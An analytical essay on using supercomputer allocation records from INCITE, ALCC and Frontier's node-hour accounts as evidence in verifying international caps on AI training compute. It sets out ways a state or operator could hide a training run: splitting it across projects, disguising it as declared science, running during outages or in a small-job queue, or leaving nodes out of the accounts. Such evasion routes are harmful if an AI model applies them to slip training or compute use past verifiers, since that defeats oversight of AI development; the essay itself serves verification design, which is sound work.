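# Peer-Reviewed Supercomputer Allocations as Declarations of Scientific Use

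## What a declaration of supercomputer use would have to prove

A supercomputer is a large set of computers, or nodes, that share a fast network and can work together on a single calculation. Scientists use them to model the climate, simulate new materials and study how proteins fold. The agencies that own public supercomputers usually give out time through allocation programmes. A research group writes a proposal, and other scientists review it. Successful projects receive a fixed amount of machine time and report afterwards on how they used it. The best-known programmes in the United States are INCITE and ALCC, which grant time on the Department of Energy's machines. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the EU and its partner states, regularly invites applications for access.

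All this leaves unusually full records of what a large computer did, and those records might have an unplanned use in verifying limits on AI training. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap the size of training runs; an early example is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Under such a cap, a state might own a supercomputer that could train a forbidden model and declare that the machine does science. Other states would need evidence for that claim. How much of it could proposals, budgets and usage reports supply?

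The hardware alone can't prove that a supercomputer is used as declared, because supercomputers can also train AI models. AI data centres take much of their architecture from supercomputers, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) by NIST, the US standards agency. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used its machine, Alps, to train Apertus, an open large language model released in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the largest version took roughly three months to train on general-purpose infrastructure that must also support many kinds of scientific work. The engineers had to adapt the system for such a long run, but they did not need a different machine.

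### Node-hours and FLOP

Operators, the organisations that run these machines, deduct time from a project's allocation in node-hours. One node-hour is the use of one node for one hour, so a job that occupies 500 nodes for ten hours uses 5,000 node-hours. The scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns nodes to them, writes a usage record for each job that lists the user, the project, the nodes, and the start and end times. AI developers more often count in GPU-hours. GPUs are the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in training. The main Apertus run took about 6 million GPU-hours, or about 1.5 million node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node.

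A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations it takes, or FLOP, where one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. There are two common ways to estimate the total:

- From the model. A rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text) and then by six. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers' own estimate, in *Apertus* (2025), is 6.74 × 10^24.
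- From the machine. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the rate at which each chip did useful work. The Apertus figures imply about 310 trillion operations per second for each GPU, roughly a third of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip of the same generation.

An auditor with only a scheduler's records has to use the machine-based estimate, but those records give only the hours, not the rate of useful work that the estimate also needs. A basic usage record does not show what the job computed.

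### Where the limits lie

Existing law uses FLOP thresholds to trigger duties. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Neither figure is a cap. Training Apertus took about two thirds of the European threshold and 7% of the American one.

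The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, proposed an actual ban at a much lower level in a draft treaty of November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses that need more study. The Apertus run was nearly seven times the proposed 10^24 cap. Its developers think 4,096 GPUs could repeat it in about 90 days, and at that pace the run would pass the cap in about two weeks.

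The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, whatever its owner uses it for, and the definition gives "every supercomputer" as an example. The draft also expressly permits and encourages research on specific applications, including climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general AI capabilities. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues expect monitored data centres to carry out only non-AI work or permitted AI work. Inspectors could require the operator to declare its workloads and have some of them rerun as a check. They could also restrict the chips' numerical precision, since many simulations need 64-bit numbers while AI training can use 16 bits or fewer.

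One clause of the treaty puts the burden of proof on the owner. If the treaty's technical body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance about a set of AI chips, the operator must switch them off. A weather service that complies with the treaty could have to shut down its supercomputer because it cannot show what the machine does.

A declaration can't prove compliance by showing that the machine did little computing. The cap applies to training runs, so a fluid simulation of 10^25 operations would be lawful, but a training run a fifth of that size would not. The auditor therefore has to learn what kind of computation took place as well as how much. "Science" is too broad a label to settle this. *Ride The Wave Build The Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026) describes supercomputing as increasingly a combination of numerical modelling and generative AI, with the two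 as peers. A useful declaration would have to separate the projects that train models from those that don't, and give the size of each training run.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA (2013) describes its task as verifying that these declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what the state has declared is true, which supports the conclusion that nobody has diverted declared material to weapons. It is complete if it includes everything the state should have declared, which supports the conclusion that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

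Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. Historically, inspectors began with the correctness of a state's first report, according to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin, which adds that completeness generally calls for a "high level of co-operation with the State". Iraq was under safeguards throughout its covert weapons programme. The IAEA uncovered the programme in 1991, and in 1995 its Board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

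For a supercomputer, correctness means that a project declared as protein folding actually used its time for protein folding. Completeness means that the log includes every job, the accounts include every group of nodes, and the state has no undeclared machine elsewhere. The analogy with nuclear safeguards is imperfect because an inspector can weigh a declared stock of uranium again next year but can't measure a node-hour after it has been used. The auditor then has to rely on records and any measurements taken at the time.

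### Which parts allocation records could serve

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, adapts an IAEA framework to computing. It divides verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of large-scale AI computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, and then subdivides each. The last column of the table is an assessment of where allocation records would fit; Baker and colleagues do not discuss them there.

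| Subgoal | What the auditor must establish | What allocation records could offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The operator has described declared uses accurately, whether training, running AI models or non-AI work | Proposals, usage records and final reports to compare with one another |
| 1.B | Accurately declared uses obey the rules | For projects that train models, the planned model and its budget |
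| 2.A | Known machines have no undeclared large-scale uses | A node-hour balance: hours the machine could have delivered, set against hours used, idle and lost to outages |
| 2.B | No hidden machines exist | Nothing |

The best fit is probably the part of 1.A that concerns non-AI work on AI chips. Baker and colleagues discuss several options for this problem in a short appendix. The owner could move the work to other kinds of chip, or the auditor could classify it from the code or from the way data moves through the machine. They also allow for methods that don't protect confidentiality when the work isn't sensitive. Much publicly funded science isn't, because the researchers intend to publish it anyway. However, a proposal is written before the job runs, so it is evidence only of intent and needs to be linked to what the processors did.

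The main worry for 2.A is that allocation totals are too coarse. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version of the Swiss model, lists an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours and a total of about 2 million for logged training runs. The logged total excludes post-training, evaluation, small test runs, idle reservations and some phases missing from the log. There is no sign of anything improper, and the project is open about being an AI project. But the difference of about 7 million GPU-hours is larger than the main run of the first Apertus. An auditor who saw only the project's name and its total could not rule out a second run of that size. The check needs at least job-level records.

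A declaration of scientific use would also have to be accurate enough to expose a run just over MIRI's cap. Such a run would be smaller than what Baker and colleagues call "large-scale", which is thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A cheater could split one run among several projects, or do part of it on a declared machine and part on a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin against such combinations, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall one.

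A rational cheater picks the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so, by Baker and colleagues' reasoning, a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Even perfect allocation records would leave subgoal 2.B to other methods, such as intelligence work and tracking chip sales.

No published verification proposal appears to use allocation programmes as evidence. The closest idea is "compute accounting", as in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips do, a verifier confirms that the registry is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This resembles a node-hour balance but lacks the proposals and peer review. Later technical work has concentrated on checking the registry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted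 Processors* (2026) addresses subgoals 1.A and 2.A and leaves open which workloads a treaty should allow, while *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) starts from electrical measurements. One plausible reason allocation programmes have been overlooked is that researchers in this field mostly have AI companies in mind, whose models and code are valuable secrets, and so have had little reason to examine the records that open research facilities already keep.

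### Who might be lying

How much a record is worth depends on who could have falsified it. There are three candidates.

A single user might train a language model with time awarded for a chemistry project, or through a stolen account. The proposal would then be false or irrelevant, but the usage record would be genuine, and the operator would have good reason to help identify the user. Allocation programmes already have some protection against such misuse, because operators want to know whether projects use their time as promised.

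The operator might run an undeclared job and delete its record, or book the hours as maintenance, so the auditor can't rely on the scheduler's log alone. The auditor also needs evidence from outside the operator's control, such as an electricity meter that somebody else reads, or reports from scientists who were waiting in the queue that week.

The state is the hardest case because it may own the machine, pay the operator and appoint the reviewers. It could therefore arrange for a fictitious project to have a proposal, favourable reviews, a matching log and a final report. Agreement among those documents would prove very little unless some of the people involved were outside the state's control. The state could also build a second machine and declare only the first. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, sets aside the problem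 of data centres that a government and its companies hide together, describing it as important but with a solution that is more political than technical.

An auditor who finds an illicit run may not know which of the three is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report, because cloud providers and host governments are better placed than foreign inspectors to notice a violation on their own premises. Their silence would then count as a sign of complicity. A supercomputer operator that catches a user's violation and reports it promptly would strengthen the case that it kept its other records honestly.

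## INCITE and ALCC: what a project declares before and after it runs

Scientists who want a large share of an American public supercomputer must first explain what they will do with it. The most detailed explanations are probably the proposals they send to INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). INCITE allocates up to 60% of the available time on two Department of Energy (DOE) machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The computing centres that operate these machines run INCITE together. ALCC allocates up to 30% of the time, and the centres' directors hand out the rest at their discretion.

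AbacusAurora, a cosmology project led by Daniel Eisenstein of Harvard, won 510,000 node-hours on Aurora for 2026. According to the project summaries from INCITE (2026), his team will simulate how matter clusters across the universe, using 35 trillion particles, and will run 200 smaller simulations. The plan is clearly not AI training, so the project is a good test of how much an auditor could confirm from the paperwork if the machine really does run cosmology during those hours.

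### The proposal

The AbacusAurora proposal is confidential, but INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* for the 2027 round show what such a document contains. A proposal's main part is a narrative of at most 15 pages, usually with about four on why the research matters, six on the objectives and five on the technical case for using such a large machine. The team also says who its members are, what each of them does and how it will divide the time.

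The narrative has to connect each goal to particular runs. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, advise applicants to describe the "shape" of their runs by giving the number of runs, the nodes per run and the hours per run for the exploratory work, the big runs and the analysis. This is close to a forecast of the scheduler's log. For AbacusAurora, an auditor would expect the usage records to show one enormous simulation and a long series of small ones. A few months of near-identical jobs on a fixed block of nodes would look inconsistent with the proposal.

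The team must also supply benchmarks, which measure how well its program runs on different numbers of nodes. INCITE's instructions for renewals include a sample table in which a calculation takes 5,000 minutes on 300 nodes and 600 minutes on 9,600 nodes. With perfect efficiency, the larger run would have taken 156 minutes. The calculation therefore uses 25,000 node-hours on 300 nodes and 96,000 on 9,600. An auditor who knows only that a project used 96,000 node-hours can't tell whether it ran the declared calculation inefficiently, or ran it efficiently and used the other 71,000 for something else. With the benchmarks and the size of each job, the auditor could narrow that down a lot.

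AI and data projects may include measurements of GPU use or power consumption in their benchmarks. A power profile would be especially useful for verification, because someone outside the project could later compare it with meter readings. Applicants produce these measurements themselves, but INCITE encourages them to run the benchmarks on the machine they are applying for and offers start-up accounts for this. If they do, the operator should have its own record of the test runs.

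### The milestone table

The milestone table is the document in an INCITE proposal closest to a declaration in the treaty sense. INCITE does not send a proposal to reviewers without one. The team lists its scientific and technical milestones for each year of the project, with the same details for every milestone. The right-hand column of the table below gives an assessment of how an auditor could use these entries. INCITE itself uses them to judge the plan and track changes in its scope.

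| What the team enters for each milestone | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Machine, node-hours and number of nodes in the main runs | Usage records, provided that someone can match jobs to milestones |
| Application, meaning the program that will do the work | The program that actually ran, which a basic usage record does not name |
| Tasks, including runs, data analysis and data reduction | The number, size and length of jobs, and the files they produced |
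| Temporary and archival storage in terabytes, and for how long | Records from the storage system |
| Dependencies on other milestones or on software still in development | The order in which jobs ran |
| Start and completion dates | Dates in the usage records |

The application entry is the most informative for telling science from AI training, but it is also the one the ordinary log can't confirm. If the table lists Abacus, the team's simulation code, an auditor needs further evidence that the processors ran it.

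The storage entries might be surprisingly helpful. A cosmological simulation writes out huge amounts of data on the positions of particles and galaxies because other astronomers want to use them. A training run mainly saves periodic copies of the model. If a project declared a large archive and left almost nothing in it, it would be worth asking why, although a determined cheater could fill the space with junk data.

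The table also records what the team planned and when, so if the project later changes course, an auditor can compare the new plan with the original. For treaty purposes, this is useful only if the auditor can be sure that nobody rewrote the table afterwards. The auditor could check it against a copy lodged with someone outside the operator's control before the first job started.

### What the reviewers can and can't vouch for

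A proposal then goes through a scientific review and a technical assessment, which INCITE (2024) describes in its policies. A panel of specialists from the field carries out the scientific review. Each proposal has one primary and two secondary reviewers, and the panel meets to discuss and rank the submissions. In the technical assessment, at least one representative of each computing centre considers whether the program is ready for the machine. A committee made up mostly of the centres' directors and senior managers makes the awards, and every project needs DOE's approval.

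The scientists judge the merit of the research, the method, the team and whether the requested time is reasonable. They can conclude that a simulation with 35 trillion particles is worth doing and that half a million node-hours is a reasonable request for it. They finish reviewing a new proposal before the project runs its first production job, so their review can't show how the project used the machine.

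Still, the reviewers' judgement of whether a request is reasonable has some value for verification. Someone who wanted to hide a training run inside a genuine chemistry project would have to request more time than the chemistry needs, justify the excess with benchmarks, and get it past people who know the codes. They would also be competing with applicants who together request about twice the time available, and the committee may trim the requests it accepts. Peer review probably keeps most padding small. It does much less against someone willing to abandon the chemistry altogether, who could then use the whole of a well-justified budget for something else.

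It also matters to another state that 10% to 15% of panel members typically work outside the United States. INCITE used 109 reviewers for the 2026 round, so the usual share would be 11 to 16 people. They can see every proposal in their panel's field, but not the discussion of any in which they have a conflict of interest. If the American government later invented a project to explain away a suspicious month on Frontier, these reviewers could say that they had never seen such a proposal.

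The reviewers have weaknesses as treaty witnesses, though, because INCITE selects them, they sign non-disclosure agreements and they receive no official information about the runs. INCITE also promises not to release any part of a proposal publicly without the project leader's permission. Inspectors would need a new rule, perhaps a condition of every award, that lets them read the proposal in confidence.

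Foreign project members may be better witnesses than foreign reviewers. INCITE accepts applications from any country and doesn't require an American partner. One of Eisenstein's co-investigators works at Durham University in England, and a chemist at the Sorbonne in Paris leads a project with 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora. These researchers would notice if they didn't receive their computing time or the promised data.

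### The 2026 round in numbers

INCITE received 142 proposals for 2026, 122 for new projects and 20 for renewals. It made 75 awards, 56 to new projects and 19 to renewals. Panels judged 88% of the proposals worthy of time, so many good projects were turned down because there was not enough machine time.

On Frontier, 50 projects received 37.0 million node-hours in total, with a median award of 700,000. Applicants had asked for 82 million. On Aurora, 37 projects received 29.3 million, with a median of 780,000. Many teams have time on both machines but can't move hours between them, so an auditor can check each machine's budget separately.

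INCITE publishes a short summary of each winning project with its title, investigators, field, machines and node-hours. For the 2027 round, applicants write the first draft of this summary, so the public reads the applicants' own account of their work, possibly edited by INCITE.

Even honest records don't match perfectly. The official announcement from INCITE (2025) gives a total of 143 proposals, one more than the programme's manager and colleagues report in their webinar. It also names Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals as the recipient of the 1.3 million node-hours that the project summaries list under Jean-Philip Piquemal of the Sorbonne. The second mismatch may reflect a change of project leader, which INCITE allows on request. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as a warning would spend much of their time on clerical matters. To identify such changes, they would need the programme's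 record of approved changes as well as the original awards.

INCITE aims to decide its 2027 awards in early November 2026, and the projects will start on 1 February. INCITE no longer offers Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne that was part of the 2026 round.

### What the team reports once it is running

After the award, the project leader sends quarterly updates on a template that INCITE provides, covering progress on the milestones and any publications, talks or prizes. These reports are the main regular evidence of what the project did, and the project team writes them. A team that had secretly trained a language model could report steady progress on its simulations for several quarters before anyone expected to see results.

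INCITE assigns every project a consultant, usually with a doctorate, who gives technical and scientific help. Oak Ridge calls them liaisons and Argonne calls them catalysts. Each usually looks after four or five projects, so about a dozen would be enough for all 50 projects on Frontier. A consultant who has helped a team tune its simulation code has a fair idea of what the team's jobs should look like, how long they should take and when something is odd. Consultants are therefore among the most useful people for an inspector to interview. However, they work for the operator, so what they say is weaker evidence if the operator or the state is under suspicion.

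The budget can change too. A project that has used its whole award may keep submitting jobs, which then wait in the queue at reduced priority. Its leader can also ask whether another programme has time to spare. If a project is using far too little of its time, the centres may give some of it to another team after a discussion with the project leader. AbacusAurora could therefore end up with more or less than the 510,000 node-hours in its summary. An auditor needs to know how many hours each project used, and only the operator's usage records show that.

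INCITE compares plan and outcome most directly when a project seeks to renew. Awards last up to three years, but the team must reapply for each year after the first. In its *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, INCITE asks for the percentage of node-hours used on each machine, the distribution of job sizes and the number of users. The team should connect this use to particular results where it can. It also returns the milestone table with the status of every item, explains serious delays and describes any change in the project's scope.

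Reviewers then decide whether the project has met its milestones and is on track for the rest. The computing centres also make a technical assessment, which should expose a false report of hours because the centres have the logs. A false account of what the jobs computed could more easily go undetected. INCITE has rejected renewals in the past, often because a project had drifted from its original scope or made too little progress, so renewal is not automatic. But teams can apply only after the programme's manager tells them they are eligible, and 19 of the 20 that applied for 2026 succeeded.

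Renewal requests are due too early to report a full year's computing. The deadline for the 2027 round was 20 July 2026, so teams had to estimate their computing for almost half of the year. Projects in their last year don't submit a renewal request. Berrill and colleagues list a project leader's duties as quarterly updates, news of important results, the annual renewal request and annual surveys, with no separate final report. Under those duties alone, a one-year project would end with its last quarterly update, though the individual centres have further rules.

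Scientific papers may appear much later. INCITE expects every paper that results from an award to carry a standard acknowledgement of the programme and the computing centre, and when a team applies again, it counts only papers with an acknowledgement. Outsiders can therefore search the literature for work done on Frontier or Aurora without asking the American government for information. If AbacusAurora publishes its simulation and other astronomers use the data, that will be strong evidence that somebody did the calculation, because 35 trillion simulated particles would be hard to fabricate convincingly.

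However, the acknowledgement doesn't state how many node-hours the work took, and the prescribed wording contains no project number. A paper can show that a project did real science, but not that it did nothing else. Some projects won't produce a paper. Companies may keep their results private if they pay the full cost of the computing, although they go through the same review and reporting as other projects. Experiments that fail for honest reasons may also go unpublished, so a reader of the literature can't always tell them from experiments that never took place.

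### ALCC

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is named after Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the part of DOE's Office of Science that supports these machines. The Office of Science manages ALCC directly. Like INCITE, ALCC seeks ambitious research and uses scientific peer review, but it selects projects that fit DOE's mission. Its allocation year runs from July to June.

The current ALCC year began in July 2026. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) puts ALCC's share at 10% to 30% of the available time on each participating machine. Applicants could ask for up to three years, with a renewal proposal for each year after the first. ALCC will take back a percentage of unused hours on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027 and give them to other projects.

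These cuts are stricter than INCITE's practice, which leaves the matter to discussion between the centre and the project. They might make cheating slightly harder, because anyone saving a year's allocation for one long, hidden training run in the spring would lose part of it before the run. The cuts also soon make the award announced in the summer out of date, so an auditor would need a dated list of every reduction and transfer.

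INCITE and ALCC allocate time on the same machine, so a team could get time for related work from both and split one training run between them. Neither programme could detect this alone. INCITE asks applicants about other computing support, but it doesn't track whether they also apply elsewhere. The operator's log would contain both halves of the run under different project names, so an auditor would have to group the jobs by user and by the files they read and wrote to find the connection.

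Because the two programs run on different calendars, an auditor accounting for all of 2026 on Frontier needs INCITE's awards for that year and ALCC's awards from two cycles. If the records carry dates, this is only a nuisance. Even so, a government that wanted to obscure a few hundred thousand node-hours might find the overlap useful.

ALCC also gives other states less independent evidence than INCITE does. The laboratories that run INCITE depend on DOE, but they have their own directors and take proposals from any field. DOE itself manages the ALCC competition and selects projects that serve its mission. That is sensible for a research programme, but it makes the selection weak evidence about whether the US government is hiding something.

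### When the declared science is an AI model

The risk discussed so far is that a project would claim to do science and train a model instead. INCITE also openly awards computing time for training models. It invites machine learning proposals and, where appropriate, sends them to an additional panel on data and AI.

The clearest example is AuroraGPT, a project led by Rick Stevens of Argonne and the University of Chicago to build large language models for science. In 2025 it had 770,000 node-hours on Aurora (INCITE, 2025). For 2026 it has 3 million, about a tenth of the node-hours INCITE awarded on the machine. The team plans models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. It will train them on general text, code, and scientific data, then adapt them into chat assistants.

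If the team spent all 3 million node-hours on one run, the run would exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP as long as each node averaged 93 trillion useful operations per second. The engineers who trained Apertus got about 310 trillion per GPU, and an Aurora node has six GPUs, although of a different make. The project won't use its whole allocation on one run, though, because it has several models to build, test and refine.

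The public summary leaves out details needed to determine whether any single run would break the limit. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Apertus, takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 420 billion tokens, less than 3% as many. Both models fit the description of AuroraGPT, so even if the summary is entirely truthful, an inspector can't determine from it whether the project is legal.

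The full proposal probably contains more. INCITE expects AI applicants to explain their training data requirements, and the milestone table should divide the node-hours among the main pieces of work. For a treaty, it would help if applicants also gave the number of parameters and tokens planned for each training run, a small addition to a form where they already state how many terabytes of archival storage they need.

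An inspector couldn't identify these projects from the field INCITE lists them under. AuroraGPT is under computer science, as expected, but a project to build a 100-billion-parameter language model from the health records of American veterans is under biological sciences. Piquemal's project, listed under chemistry, will run quantum simulations of RNA and drug molecules and use the results to train a model called FeNNix-Bio. The summary gives a single figure of 1.3 million node-hours for the simulations and training together. Training may well be a small part of that, but the published record doesn't give a breakdown.

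The veterans' project has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier, exactly the median award there. A run using all of that time would reach 10^24 FLOP if each of the four GPUs in a node averaged about 100 trillion useful operations per second. That is roughly a quarter of AMD's stated peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic on that chip, so a competent team could plausibly manage it. About 25 of INCITE's 50 projects on Frontier have at least as many hours. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an auditor would have to worry about a false description in any of them, whatever their subject.

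## One year of Frontier's node-hours, added up

INCITE's published awards give the time that each project may use, but not how much it did use or whether the machine had room for anything else. An auditor needs a node-hour balance to find that out, and Frontier's operator, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, publishes nearly everything needed to draw one up. The facility reports to DOE every year on how its machines performed. The totals for 2024 come from *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025). No later year seems to be available, since the list on the facility's *Center Reports* page still ended with 2024 in late July 2026.

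| Entry for 2024 | Node-hours | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|
| Available outside outages | 83,607,613 | 100% |
| INCITE | 43,394,129 | 51.9% |
| ALCC | 18,785,422 | 22.5% |
| Discretionary projects | 6,773,090 | 8.1% |
| Used outside the three programmes | 3,500,582 | 4.2% |
| Idle | 11,154,390 | 13.3% |

The last two entries are remainders. Frontier ran jobs for 72,453,223 node-hours, or 86.66% of the available time. DOE's formula for this figure doesn't exclude jobs run by staff or vendors, so it should include every job the scheduler logged. The three programmes account for about 69 million of those hours, which leaves 3.5 million for everybody else.

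Someone who wanted to hide a training run could put it inside a declared project, as the previous section discussed. Otherwise, the run would have to fit into the 14.7 million node-hours in the last two rows or into time that the balance leaves out.

### From node-hours to FLOP

To judge whether 14.7 million node-hours is a lot, an auditor has to convert the figure into FLOP. Each Frontier node has four MI250X GPUs, and AMD, which makes them, lists a peak speed of 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each. Training never reaches that peak, but if it reaches a third of it, roughly what the Apertus engineers got from their Nvidia chips, a node does about 510 trillion useful operations per second, or 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

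| Size of run | Why it matters | Node-hours on Frontier | Share of 2024's available time | Time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 5,600 | under 0.01% | 35 minutes |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban | 560,000 | 0.7% | 57 hours |
| 6.7 × 10^24 | Apertus | 3.7 million | 4.5% | 16 days |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of high impact | 5.6 million | 6.6% | 24 days |
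| 10^26 | Former US reporting threshold | 56 million | 66% | 8 months |

The efficiency is an assumption, and a poorly tuned run could easily need twice as many hours. There is also a limit to how efficient a cheater could be. Oak Ridge's best result on a mixed-precision benchmark, which relies heavily on low-precision arithmetic, was 11.39 × 10^18 operations per second. If the test used all of Frontier's nodes, each did about 4.2 × 10^18 operations per hour. At that rate, 240,000 node-hours would be enough for 10^24 FLOP. Real training would be slower than such a carefully tuned test, but a cautious inspector might use the rate anyway.

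Developers of the largest commercial models rarely disclose how much computing they used, so it is hard to say how Frontier compares with the biggest runs of 2026. At the assumed rate, Frontier could have performed about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, more than enough to exceed MIRI's proposed cap. The whole machine could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half days.

An auditor would have to account for all but 0.7% of the year's node-hours to rule out a single run of that size. The time used outside the programmes is about six times that 0.7%, and the idle time is 20 times it.

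### How much time was there?

Anyone can check the figure for available time by multiplying the number of nodes by the hours in the year and by the share of the year in which the machine was up. Summit, Frontier's predecessor, had 4,608 nodes and ran for 297 days in 2024 before Oak Ridge retired it. It was up for 98.53% of that period. Multiplying these gives 32,362,990 node-hours, which is very close to the published figure of 32,363,750.

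The published figures for Frontier are inconsistent. Abraham and colleagues describe a machine of 9,856 nodes in 77 cabinets that was up for 98.49% of the year. That machine should have had 85.3 million node-hours available, 1.7 million more than they report. Their total would fit a machine with about 9,664 nodes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* gives approximately 74 cabinets and 9,400 nodes, which is too few to reach the reported total, since 9,400 nodes could have delivered only 82.6 million node-hours even with no downtime.

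The most likely explanation is that Frontier grew during the year. At 128 nodes per cabinet, 74 cabinets hold 9,472 nodes and 77 hold 9,856, and 9,664 is exactly halfway between. If Oak Ridge added three cabinets around the middle of 2024, the published total is right to within about 1,000 node-hours. This may be a coincidence, but a dated list of installed nodes would show whether Frontier grew, and inspectors should ask for one. An operator that left 192 nodes out of its accounts for a year could use 1.7 million node-hours unseen, enough for three runs of 10^24 FLOP.

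The calculation also includes outages, which kept Frontier down for 1.51% of the year, or about 133 hours. The assessment also gives its scheduled availability, which excludes planned maintenance, and the average times between interruptions and between failures. These figures imply 12 outages, nine planned and three unplanned, with the unplanned ones lasting about 16 hours in total. The four measures are consistent with one another, so nobody seems to have changed one of them carelessly, though someone who wanted to invent an outage could recalculate all four.

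This matters because Abraham and colleagues count only the node-hours used "outside of outage periods", so the balance does not include anything run during an outage. The 133 hours come to about 1.3 million node-hours, more than twice what a run at MIRI's cap needs. The planned outages lasted 13 hours on average, so a cheater would have to spread the run over at least four or five of them and save the model's state in between. This would be awkward but possible, and users would see only that the machine was closed for maintenance.

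### Idle nodes

On average, about 1,290 of Frontier's nodes had no job running while the machine was up. Some were probably broken. The calculation for Summit works only if every node counts as available whenever the system as a whole is running, so a node awaiting repair would appear idle.

Large jobs probably explain much of the rest. DOE wants Frontier to run calculations that would not fit on smaller machines, and its target is for 35% of the node-hours used to go to jobs that use at least a fifth of the nodes. In 2024, those jobs took 57.55%. The scheduler has to keep nodes empty until enough are free for one of these jobs to start.

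Idle time is therefore spread across different nodes, often for short periods, and nobody could combine 11 million such hours to train a model. But a cheater could use a queue that Oak Ridge introduced in 2024 for long, small jobs, which can occupy up to 64 nodes for up to 24 hours. Keeping 64 nodes busy for the whole year, restarting every day from a saved copy of the model, would use 562,000 node-hours, almost exactly the amount in a run at MIRI's cap. Those 64 nodes are a twentieth of the number that were idle on average.

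An untampered scheduler would log such a run as time used, so an operator could pass it off as idle time only by suppressing the records. An independent meter would still record the power the nodes drew.

An auditor also can't tell from the percentage alone whether the idle time is suspicious. Argonne National Laboratory reports that Polaris, its smaller machine, was in use for 94.7% of its available time in 2024. The figure for Summit in its final year was 73.34%. Idle time thus ranged from 5% to 27% on three machines that belong to the same agency and are all presumably run honestly. A sudden change in one machine's idle time might be more informative than the level, but it can also have innocent causes, such as a larger share of big jobs.

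### Three totals for INCITE

INCITE's budget on Frontier for 2024 was 38,755,000 node-hours. The 43,394,129 in the table are 112% of that. Elsewhere in the assessment, however, Abraham and colleagues explain that the programme reached 112% only by 31 January 2025, because projects without a renewal could keep running for a thirteenth month. At the end of December it stood at 105.3%, or 40.8 million. (The sentence with this figure refers to "INCITE 2023", apparently a slip.)

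So the table seems to mix 12 months of the machine's time with 13 months of INCITE's. Taking out the 2.6 million node-hours of January 2025 raises the 2024 use outside the three programmes from 3.5 million to 6.1 million.

Even this may not be right, because some projects from INCITE's 2023 round probably also ran into a thirteenth month, January 2024. Their hours that month would belong to the calendar year but not to the 2024 programme, so the 6.1 million would include them. If the carried-over hours were similar in both Januaries, they would cancel out and leave about 3.5 million after all.

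Another table in the same assessment puts INCITE at 61.8% of the time delivered to the three programmes, which implies a third figure. With ALCC and discretionary use unchanged, INCITE would have used about 41.3 million node-hours, leaving 5.5 million outside the programmes.

There is no reason to suspect that Oak Ridge is hiding anything. The programmes that share the machine follow different calendars, and staff compiled the tables for different purposes. But the uncertainty in the INCITE figure alone is 2.6 million node-hours, more than four runs at MIRI's cap. The operator would have to report every entry for the same period for a balance to be useful at that scale.

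The table of programmes for Summit contains a simpler mistake. Its lines add up to 21.5 million node-hours, but the printed total is 29.9 million, which is over 6 million more than all of Summit's users together consumed that year. An inspector with only the published report would have to ask about the discrepancy.

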